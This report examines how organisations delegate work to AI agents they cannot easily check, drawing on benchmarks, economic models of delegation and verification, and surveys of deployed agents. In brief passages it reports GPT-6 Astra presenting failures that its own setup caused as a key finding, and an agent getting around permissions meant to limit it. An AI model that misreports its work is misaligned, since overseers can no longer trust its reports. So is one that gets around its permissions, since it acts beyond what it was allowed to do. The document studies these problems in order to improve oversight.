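# How organisations adopt and oversee AI agents whose work they cannot readily assess

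## Judging an AI agent's work, and what organisations do when they cannot

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to carry out a task over several steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write software, compile research, deal with customers and process paperwork. Some of these tasks would take a person hours or days, and the manager who assigns one may not be able to see the faults in the finished work. Economists, management scholars and computer scientists have begun to study how organisations handle this problem, and in particular whether clear oversight arrangements lead them to use agents more.

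*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. Drawing on existing definitions, it counts a system as more of an agent if it works in a complicated environment, pursues goals that nobody has broken into steps for it, takes instructions in plain language and then runs with little supervision, or lets the language model decide what to do next. Because supervision is one of these factors, the same software can be more of an agent in a company that supervises it less.

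A hypothetical manufacturer gives an AI agent the common job of processing the 300 supplier invoices it receives each day. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, compares the supplier, quantities and prices, and looks for the warehouse's delivery note. It then either proposes a payment or sets the invoice aside with a question. The manufacturer has delegated this work to the agent, whether or not anybody checks the result.

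### Four questions about evaluability

Evaluability means how cheaply, quickly and reliably an organisation can tell whether an agent's work is good. Verification is the act of checking a particular piece of that work for errors, by a person or by an automatic test. Evaluability depends on the organisation as well as the task, since a firm with three accountants can judge an invoice agent better than a firm with none. It breaks down into four questions:

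1. Can anyone judge a single output right or wrong?
2. What does judging it cost?
3. How soon does an error show?
4. Does past performance predict the next task?

AI agents' tasks usually have no single correct answer, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Judging their work is often like checking an invoice for "consultancy, March", which has no delivery note behind it and which two experienced accountants could disagree about paying, whereas an invoice for 400 brackets at €2.10 can be checked against the order. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Remote Labor Index*, when they built a test of agents on real freelance projects. They first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a piece of design work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they used overall judgements by trained evaluators instead.

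Even a poor agent can be useful when there is a clear test of whether its work is correct. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Its success rate rose from close to zero on a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. These competitions often supply test cases, so a developer can keep generating programs until one passes.

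Economic models of delegation treat the cost of checking work as a separate variable. To check the agent's match properly, a clerk has to open the order and the delivery note, which is most of the work the agent was meant to save. At two minutes each, 300 invoices a day take ten hours to check.

The research group Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it tried current models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They count this as failure because a person would still have to find and fix each mistake. Some of the mistakes were hard to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented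 those failures as a key finding about the models, and anyone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

Checking may get harder as agents improve. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of scattered source files, weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would catch only by combining several sources. The scores are out of date because Anthropic has since replaced the best performer, Claude Fable 5, but the shift in the type of error matters more for planning checks.

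Organisations could cut the cost of judging by having a second AI system do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of this on the Remote Labor Index projects. The researchers tuned an AI judge until its acceptance rate on older models matched that of human evaluators, about 3%, and then applied it to newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where humans accepted 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch that. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use one to choose between agents. It is less reliable for deciding whether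 to accept a given piece of work, because a judge tuned on last year's agent may be too lenient with this year's.

Errors also differ in how long they stay hidden. A supplier who is underpaid will complain within weeks, but one who is paid twice may keep quiet, and the company will learn of the error at the annual audit or never. The agent's record then looks better than it should, and the errors missing from it are the expensive ones. Some work can only be judged some time after delivery, which is why Mazeika and colleagues left out projects such as search engine optimisation.

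An agent's success on difficult work does not reliably show that it can do simple work, although a manager would usually draw that conclusion about an accountant. Across the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as the time a human needed for the job went up. Models failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In coding, the researchers note, jobs that take people longer do tend to be harder for AI. A thousand correct payments for brackets are a good reason to trust the agent with the next order of brackets, but only weak evidence that it can handle its first invoice in a foreign currency. An average error rate from a random sample of payments would have the same limitation.

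### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and companies that sell AI models publish the results. The Remote Labor Index, among the most realistic, consists of 240 projects, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The benchmark's main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

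A buyer can infer that about four in ten such commissions would come back in acceptable condition, but cannot tell which ones. The evaluators could tell because they had the professional's finished version to compare with the agent's. Three evaluators judged each project, taking an average of 11.4 minutes each, and the majority decided. A buyer commissioning new work has no finished version for comparison, and would probably need more than the evaluators' combined half hour or so per project to reach an equally reliable verdict.

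The evaluators also reached their 94.4% agreement when much of the work was plainly bad. They found over a third of deliverables incomplete and more than a sixth corrupted. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

A buyer could reasonably reject all the work unread when the score was 2.5%. At 41.3%, much of the work is usable but more of it is not, so its value to the buyer depends on how easily someone can sort it. Sorting has become more important as the score has risen, and would continue to do so until failures were rare or harmless enough to ignore.

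Most organisations will not find their own task in a benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, and found that the benchmarks covered 924 of those tasks. Mercor builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing a gap, but the gap is large. The invoice agent's work is better covered than most, because Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include accounting tasks that involve accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. However, they do not include the manufacturer's own suppliers or its unusual cases.

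Benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, passed one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Kapoor and colleagues write that many benchmarks serve researchers who compare models, whereas a buyer needs to know what an acceptable result costs in dollars. They add that agents can do well on a benchmark through shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

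Scores are still a reasonable guide to which agents deserve a trial, but the trial has to use the organisation's own work and standards, as Epoch's did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Four responses

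One option for the manufacturer's invoices is per-action approval, which requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. The agent prepares every payment and a clerk releases it. No money leaves without a human decision, but someone now has to do those ten hours of checking each day. If nearly every payment is fine, the clerk may stop looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

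The company could instead restrict the agent to work that is easy to check. It might give the agent only invoices of up to €1,000 that exactly match an order and a delivery note, and use ordinary software to confirm the match. This is safe and cheap, but it saves less than it seems to, because the invoices that pass this test are the ones that gave the clerks the least trouble. Similarly, Epoch AI now partly automates one narrow job, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues say this is because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. It probably also helps that a bad chart is easy to spot.

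A withheld task is one that an agent might do well but that the organisation does not give it. The manufacturer might reserve disputed invoices, first payments to new suppliers and changes of bank details for its own staff. A company withholds some tasks by restricting an agent to easy work, but it may also withhold a task even though it could check the result, because a single error would be ruinous. When a task is withheld, the finance director sees neither errors nor forgone savings, and the agent builds no record that might change the director's mind. Researchers cannot find withheld tasks in usage logs either, because the logs contain only the tasks people handed over.

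Unchecked use means acting on an agent's output without verifying it. For example, the agent pays suppliers and the company waits for complaints. This is defensible where errors are small, reversible and quickly noticed, but a duplicate payment won't be noticed quickly if the supplier doesn't report it. Unchecked use can also occur where official policy requires approval. If a clerk releases 300 payments without opening a single order, the payments are unchecked, and a study that relies only on the written policy will misclassify the company.

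One finance department could do all of these at once for different invoices. To do so deliberately, it needs an oversight mechanism, which is a defined arrangement for who checks an agent, when, with what evidence, and with what power to stop or reverse it. For example, a rule could require the financial controller to review every payment above €5,000 before the bank sends it, with the invoice, order and delivery note on one screen and the authority to cancel. "A human stays in the loop" is too vague to meet the definition. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), organisations that adopt agents have particular difficulty with the conditions under which an agent has authority to act.

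### Three meanings of adoption

Whether oversight increases adoption depends on what a researcher measures: whether an organisation uses agents at all, which tasks it gives them, or how far they may act without approval. Suppose one manufacturer gives its agent all 300 invoices and has a clerk release every payment, while a competitor gives its agent 30 simple invoices and lets it pay them. A survey would count both as adopters, although the first has delegated more work and the second has given its agent more freedom.

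The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. If an auditor requires the controller to approve every payment, the agent can no longer pay invoices on its own, but the finance director may feel able to give it harder invoices because of this check. A study of the agent's permissions would find that the organisation relied on it less, while a study of its tasks would find that the organisation relied on it more. Different people may also make these decisions. A board may buy the software, a department head may choose the tasks and a controller may set the payment limits, so evidence about what influences one decision may not apply to the others. Organisations choose how far an agent may act, and the World Economic Forum (2025) advises treating autonomy and authority as design choices rather than fixed properties of a system, and setting them according to the agent's function, its risks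 and the oversight it needs.

Common measures of adoption often capture less than any of the three. For example, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) reports that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years. This figure measures intent to adopt, which may or may not lead to use.

Usage figures can also include people who barely use AI. In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) notes that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts as active anyone who has performed one intentional action in the past 28 days. He cites data from the monitoring company ActivTrak in which 57% of people who use AI at work spend under 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Young is a consultant promoting his own measurement method, and he acknowledges that its thresholds have not yet been tested against real outcomes, but his criticism of counting active users does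 not depend on those thresholds.

He also warns against combining different figures on failure. One study found that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Another found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The consultancy Gartner predicts that over 40% of agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. Only Gartner's figure is specifically about agents, and it is a forecast.

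## Two economic models of delegating work that is costly to check

In economics, a principal is someone who relies on another party to act and cannot see everything that party does, such as a finance director who hands invoices to an AI agent. Principals usually protect themselves by rewarding good results, monitoring the work and penalising failures. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods might not work on AI agents, because agents act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

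Two models from early 2026 predict what people would do in the director's position. The first follows a single employee who can pass a task to an AI system. It predicts that people who cannot check the AI's work sometimes avoid using it and sometimes use it unchecked. The second covers a whole economy in which automation gets cheaper faster than checking does, and it mostly predicts unchecked use.

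### An employee who can delegate

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models one employee with one task. The employee chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. If the check finds an error, the employee redoes the task. The manufacturer's clerk, for example, could match an invoice by hand, let the agent match it and release the payment without checking, or let the agent match it and then open the order and the delivery note to check the match.

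| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability of delegating the task | Employee chooses, 0 to 1 |
| s | Checking effort | Employee chooses, 0 to 1 |
| α | How good the employee is at finding AI errors | Varies, 0 to 1 |
| β | How efficiently the employee does the task by hand | Varies, 0 to 1 |
| p_w | Chance that the employee's own work is right | 0.75 |
| p_a | Chance that the AI's work is right | 0.65 |
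| φ(s) | Chance that a check finds an AI error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| C_w | Cost to the employee of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) |
| C_a | Cost of running the AI | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Cost to the employee of checking | s |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Employee's gain from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Institution's gain from success and loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
| ξ | Share of the employee's costs that the institution bears | 0.3 |

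Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make the model's thresholds visible, so the results below illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size. Under these values, the AI is free to run but less accurate than the employee, and the institution has more at stake than the employee does.

The task can succeed in three ways. The employee does it correctly by hand, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong, the check finds the error and the employee's own attempt is right. Adding the three gives:

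Chance of success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The expected cost is the cost of manual work if the employee does not delegate. If the employee does, it is the cost of running the AI, checking its work and redoing whatever the check catches:

Cost = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w]

The employee's payoff is b_W times the chance of success, minus ℓ_W times the chance of failure, minus the cost. The institution's payoff has the same form, but uses the institution's own gain and loss and subtracts only ξ times the cost. The employee picks d and s to maximise their own payoff, and the institution must accept the result.

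For any given checking effort, the employee's payoff is a straight line in d. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the employee should either always delegate or never do so. The employee effectively works out the best amount of checking for a delegated task, then compares delegating with that much checking to doing the task by hand. A tiny change in ability can therefore move d from 0 to 1.

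The move from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual under the default values, because the best checking effort rises smoothly from zero as α increases. It becomes a jump if even a little checking has a disproportionately high cost, for example because a clerk has to find two files before seeing anything useful. Huang and colleagues show this by setting the cost of checking to √s. They also add a cost that grows with the square of d, which creates a middle range where the employee delegates only some of the time. Some employees in the model still harm the institution by delegating.

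### What the default numbers imply

An employee with β = 0.5, for whom manual work costs 2.5, gets 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2 from working by hand. Delegating without checking gives the employee 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, a gain of 1.1, but lowers the institution's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9, a loss of 1.85.

The employee and the institution fare differently because delegation lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the employee and 26 to the institution. The lower success rate therefore lowers the employee's expected payoff by 1.4, which is less than the 2.5 saved in effort. It lowers the institution's expected payoff by 2.6, and the institution gets only 0.75 of the saving. Nobody in this example is lazy or overconfident, and the employee would work by hand if they had the institution's stakes, because unchecked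 delegation would then lose them 0.1.

The same formulas give these results for other employees, with gains and losses measured against manual work:

| Employee | Best choice for the employee | Chance of success | Employee's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, α = 0 | Delegate, no checking | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| β = 0.5, α = 1 | Delegate, s ≈ 0.68 | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |
| β = 0.75, α just above 0.25 | Delegate, s ≈ 0.55 | 71% | About 0 | −0.95 |
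| β = 0.9, α = 0 | Work by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.9, α just above 0.59 | Delegate, s ≈ 0.87 | 78% | About 0 | 0.72 |

At α = 1, an employee checking as hard as possible would find two-thirds of the AI's errors. With β = 0.5, the employee checks less hard and finds 58% of them, but the AI and employee together still succeed more often than either alone. At the same β, the employee does no checking until α reaches about 0.18, and the institution is worse off than without AI until α reaches about 0.37.

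The employee with β = 0.9 is so quick by hand that unchecked delegation isn't worth the extra failures. This employee avoids the AI until α reaches about 0.59, then delegates everything and checks heavily, so being able to judge the AI's work leads to more use of it. At β = 0.5 the employee delegates at every level of α, so better checking changes the quality of the work but not the amount delegated. A survey measuring only whether staff use AI would find an effect of evaluability only among the quick employees.

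More delegation can leave the institution worse off. The employee with β = 0.75 starts to delegate when α passes 0.25. At that point, checking catches only about a fifth of the errors, but this is just enough to make delegation worthwhile for the employee. A short training course that raised α from 0.24 to 0.26 would lower the institution's payoff by about 0.86 per task. A better AI can have a similar effect. If its success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.70, an employee with β = 0.8 and α = 0 switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

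AI also changes which employees are worth most to the institution. Before AI, only β matters, and an employee with β = 0.5 is worth more than a slower one with β = 0.1 (6.75 against 6.15). With AI, the slower employee is worth more if they have α = 1 and the faster one has α = 0 (8.0 against 4.9).

An institution that can observe checking effort could pay for it directly. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the β = 0.5 employee starts to check at α ≈ 0.14 instead of α ≈ 0.18. But effort is hard to observe. The manufacturer's software can record that a clerk opened the delivery note, and a clerk who wants the reward can open it without reading it.

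Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone matched the expert labels in 17 (44.7%), the AI alone in 14 (36.8%) and the clinician with AI in 15 (39.5%). From this they infer a low α of 0.108, and the model predicts that the clinician would do better working alone. The estimate of how many AI errors the clinician catches rests on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician with AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. Experimenters can measure error detection more directly by planting mistakes in work that a manager reviews.

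The data exclude cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because the model assumes that checkers can miss errors but never raise false alarms. In practice, a nervous clerk who rejects valid payments adds work and delays suppliers, so the model probably makes checking look somewhat better than it is.

### When nobody knows how good the agent is

The basic model assumes that the employee knows the AI's success rate, but the manufacturer's clerk does not know it on the agent's first day and may still not know it a year later if suppliers don't report duplicate payments.

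Huang and colleagues extend the model to an employee who is mistaken about the rate, which stays at 0.65. With α = 0, an employee who knows the true rate delegates if β is below 0.72. The cut-off rises to 0.86 for an employee who believes the rate is 0.70, and falls to 0.58 for one who believes it is 0.60. An employee with β = 0.8 who believes the rate is 0.70 therefore expects to gain 0.3 from delegating without checking, but actually loses 0.4, and the institution loses 2.3.

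Pessimism protects the institution from some bad delegation, but it also leads employees to withhold tasks that are worth delegating. An employee with β = 0.9 who believes the rate is 0.60 won't delegate until α reaches about 0.93, instead of 0.59. At α = 0.8 this employee keeps working by hand and forgoes a gain of 0.27, while the institution forgoes 1.2, and neither would notice the loss.

Many organisations are unsure of the AI's success rate rather than mistaken about it. In this model, that uncertainty makes no difference by itself. The payoff is linear in the success rate, so an employee who thinks 0.55 and 0.75 equally likely acts exactly like one who is sure of 0.65. This result holds because the model covers a single task and a person who cares only about the average payoff. Uncertainty can matter to an organisation with thousands of tasks ahead, because it can learn the rate, and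 to one that a single bad payment could ruin, because it will care about more than the average.

Not knowing an agent's success rate is therefore a different problem from time-consuming checks, although either can keep a task away from the agent. When checks are time-consuming, the clerk may know that the agent errs on one invoice in a hundred and still need ten hours a day to find the three bad ones. Only faster checks will help. When the success rate is unknown, clerks can learn it by checking every payment in a limited trial, then apply it to all later payments of the same kind. A check during the trial is thus worth more than the error it catches, but the model leaves out this extra value because it has no later tasks.

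The two problems can also occur together. An organisation learns little from a trial if the people checking the work miss most of the errors, and it learns nothing if α = 0.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the full range of tasks in an economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Every task i has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is:

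c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]

H_i is the complexity of the task, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is a firm's private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is:

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the checker's wage, t_fb is the time until the true result is known, and S_nm is the checker's stock of experience. A longer wait raises the cost of checking because whoever signs off remains answerable until the result is in. Experience lowers it because an expert can often foresee the result, but experts are expensive. If wages are proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41% more.

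The formula combines the cost of judging and the delay before an error shows into one number, which is convenient but crude. A duplicate payment may not surface until the annual audit, even though a clerk with the ledger open can spot it in two minutes. The formula gives sensible answers only if t_fb means the time until someone could first get reliable evidence.

Automation makes sense when c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task. Verification is affordable when c_H is below a budget B, the most that the firm will pay to check the task. Together these conditions divide work into four zones:

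| | Verification is affordable | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The invoice for 400 brackets belongs in the safe industrial zone. The invoice for "consultancy, March" may belong in the runaway risk zone, since an agent can approve it in seconds but it is expensive to check whether the agent should have. Catalini and colleagues cite corporate strategy and venture capital as work that is very expensive to verify, because the results take years to appear.

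Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. As computing power grows, the first share approaches 100%, while human experience limits the second. The gap can understate the risk, though. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 50 are cheap to automate and 50 are affordable to verify, but only 20 are both. The gap is zero, yet 30 tasks are in the runaway risk zone because they are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the size of that zone drives the risk.

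### Avoidance or unchecked use

One might expect a firm to keep a task away from an agent if it cannot afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will use the agent anyway. They measure the resulting harm as:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow what people want, from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can afford to verify half of it, and τ is 0.9, the harm is 50 units.

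A firm then chooses its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓ × X_A, where ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of harm. Fines, insurance premiums, lawsuits and lost reputation all raise ℓ. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm gains almost nothing from checking and spends almost nothing on it. Competition makes this worse, because buyers cannot tell verified work from unverified work and a firm that checks less can charge less. A firm that develops better checks also bears their full cost, while its rivals learn from them for free.

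The calculation takes the amount of agent work as given, which weakens this argument. The firm can choose how much to check but cannot withhold the task, which is partly why avoidance does not appear in the result. In the firm's full problem, which the paper states in a footnote but does not solve, the firm also chooses how much work to give to agents, and a high ℓ could lead it to give them less.

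The calculation also leaves out revenue, which in the full problem depends on how much of the work is verified. A firm could therefore have a reason to check even when ℓ is zero. The budget collapses only if customers pay as much for unverified work as for verified work. That is plausible when faults take years to appear, but much less so when customers will notice them within a week. Catalini and colleagues describe this part of their argument as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

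Huang and colleagues' model shows when each response makes sense. When checking is useless, the employee delegates if the effort saved is greater than the loss from extra failures:

C_w − C_a > (b_W + ℓ_W) × (p_w − p_a)

Suppose it costs the manufacturer €5 to have a clerk process a consultancy invoice, and it has no affordable way to check the agent's work. The agent makes two more bad decisions per hundred invoices than the clerk does, and each costs €1,000 on average, so the extra errors cost €20 per invoice. If the errors are overpayments, the manufacturer bears the whole €20 and should keep the work with the clerk. If they are underpayments to small suppliers who rarely notice, the manufacturer might bear only €4, and using the agent unchecked would save it €1 per invoice.

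The outcome also depends on who decides. A finance director who answers for the overpayments would withhold these invoices from the agent. A clerk who has permission to use the agent, and who would suffer little from a bad payment, may release them for payment without opening them. Both predictions can then be true inside one company, if its policy is to avoid using the agent for these invoices but its clerks use it anyway and don't check its work.

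The conflict lessens as agents improve. If the agent is right as often as the employee, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and unchecked delegation benefits both the employee and the institution. With the default numbers and β = 0.5, the institution gains 0.75. This assumes that the agent's errors are no more harmful than the employee's, which can't be inferred from an average success rate.

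Firms' behaviour so far does not settle whether they avoid delegating work that is costly to check or delegate it and leave it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products made text, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits avoidance at least as well as unchecked use, although early models could do little else well. Some teams also limit how many steps an agent may take before a person looks, which suggests that they are holding back. However, firms that release agent work unread have no reason to advertise it, so unchecked use may be more common than it appears.

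If firms hold back, better checking should lead them to use agents more. Catalini and colleagues describe a policy that caps the total harm X_A, which limits agent work to the cap divided by (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v). If the verifiable share s_v rises from 50% to 75%, the firm may give agents twice as much work. Where ℓ is zero and no cap exists, the same improvement does not change how much a firm delegates. The effect of oversight on adoption therefore depends on whether someone makes the firm pay for its errors.

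### Can checking capacity grow?

The prediction that unchecked use will spread also depends on human checking capacity growing slowly. Catalini and colleagues argue that it may even shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and automation removes the routine tasks on which juniors learn. In their simplified model, experience settles at:

S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / δ

T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. If δ is 0.1 and people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, their experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to 10%, experience falls to 2 and every check costs two and a half times as much. Raising practice to 40% would bring experience back to 5.

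The logic is sound, but the evidence is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A decline in junior employment could leave fewer experts in ten years. The figure does not show whether anyone has become worse at checking or how well simulated practice would replace real work.

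The slow growth of human capacity to check work is also partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it can be automated, as with a unit test that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. Human verification then includes only the checks that nobody has yet managed to automate, so its growth is bound to look slow. A manufacturer that writes software to match invoices against orders has greatly increased its capacity to check, even if its clerks are no faster than before.

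The model's own formula allows for this. Halving the time it takes for an error to appear cuts the cost of a check as much as doubling the checker's experience does, and a firm can often halve that time within months by keeping better records. The gap between automation and verification widens only if the cost of automating falls faster than such improvements lower the cost of checking. The model does not estimate either rate.

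Firms could also have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so that the firm records more verification while the real quality falls. They assume this effect is large but do not measure it. There is reason to take the warning seriously, because the AI judge of GPT-5.5's freelance work accepted nearly three times as much of it as people did. The warning applies much less to ordinary matching software, whose results do not depend on how plausible an invoice looks.

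Finally, a principal needs to check less if the agent narrows down what needs checking. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must pick one of several options and can pay to inspect any of them. An agent knows each option's value but may lie because it has preferences of its own. Suppose the manufacturer needs a new supplier, only one of 20 candidates is suitable, and vetting each costs €50. Vetting them in random order would take about ten checks on average, costing about €500. If the agent must propose one candidate and knows that the manufacturer will vet that candidate and reject it if it is unsuitable, the agent has a reason to propose the suitable one, and the manufacturer needs only one €50 check.

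Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that neither inspecting options without consulting the agent nor inspecting only what the agent proposes is reliably close to the best policy. When consulting the agent is free, however, a company can either inspect the agent's proposal or pick the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything, and the better of these two rules always achieves at least a third of the best possible result. This guarantee requires an inspection that reveals an option's true value, and a company has no such inspection for the work it finds hardest to judge.

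## How teams limit and check the agents they have deployed

An organisation that struggles to check an agent's work can still hand over the task but restrict what the agent may do along the way. The most detailed evidence on such restrictions is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot, and the survey figures below come from this group unless stated otherwise. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

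| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 68% | 41 of 60 survey responses |
| The team uses some form of human evaluation | 74% | 23 of 31 survey responses |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| The builder says that no alternative exists to compare the agent with | 26% | 8 of 31 survey responses |

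### What the figures measure

A step is a single action, such as a call to the language model or the use of a tool. An invoice agent that opens the order, opens the delivery note and compares the prices takes at least three steps. Ten steps might be enough for one invoice but not for a day's batch. Of the 60 agents, 28 ran for four steps or fewer, 13 for five to ten and 10 for tens of steps, while 4 had no limit.

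Pan and colleagues describe these as steps before human intervention, but they asked survey respondents how many steps could run "until user input is required". An agent that answers a question in three steps and then waits for the next question counts towards the 68%, even if nobody has checked its answer. The figure therefore probably overstates how often people check agents' work. Some agents also stop early because their tasks are short, and interviewed teams said they cap steps to save time and computing costs as well as to keep agents reliable.

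Prototypes and research systems tended to run for longer. When Pan and colleagues included them, raising the number of answers to 89, more agents ran for tens of steps or without a limit. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict agents in production. Long-running prototypes may instead be less likely to reach production. Oversight concerns would then affect which agents a company uses as well as how far it lets them act.

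The figure for human evaluation comes from a question that let respondents tick every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output. The human methods included expert review, checking citations, ratings by a crowd and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Ticking one does not mean that a person checks every output, or that the team relies mainly on people. Of the 31 respondents, 16 also used model-based methods, such as having a second AI system judge the output, and 13 used fixed rules such as syntax checks. Pan and colleagues recruited through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share of teams using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

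Most of the interviewed teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions of it. Building a benchmark can be slow. One team spent months writing about 40 scenarios, and a second team took six months to reach roughly 100. A team that builds voice agents would need a different benchmark for each client, because every client has its own products and tools. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research at Microsoft in which many teams had no effective way to evaluate such models beyond basic health checks.

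The 26% who had nothing to compare their agent with chose the answer that it provides "truly novel functionality". That is the builders' own opinion, and a manager who remembers how staff used to do the job might disagree. Another 11 of the 31 said that alternatives might exist but they had not formally compared them. Twelve had made a comparison, and ten of these would choose the agent, which they had helped to build. Comparison can be difficult even when an alternative exists. One human resources agent replaced a mixture of document searches, human procedures and older software, and its team could compare completion times but not how well the technology worked. The manufacturer can make a comparison more easily because its clerks and its invoice agent process the same kind of invoice, so it can compare their errors.

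### The limits that teams impose

Six of the 20 teams give their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a fix, but engineers decide what to execute. Under the same limit, the invoice agent could read the ledger and recommend a payment, but a clerk would have to enter it. Read-only access stops the agent from doing damage directly, though an engineer or clerk can still act on a bad recommendation without checking it. The agent may also expose what it reads, and 20 of 29 survey respondents said their agent retrieves confidential data.

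Three teams use a sandbox, a separate environment in which the agent's mistakes cannot affect live systems. An agent that migrates old code writes and tests its changes in a copy of the live system, and the changes reach the real code only after automatic checks. Another team built a layer of functions between the agent and its live tools, and the agent can use only those functions. A different team tried to give its agent the same permissions as the agent's user, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

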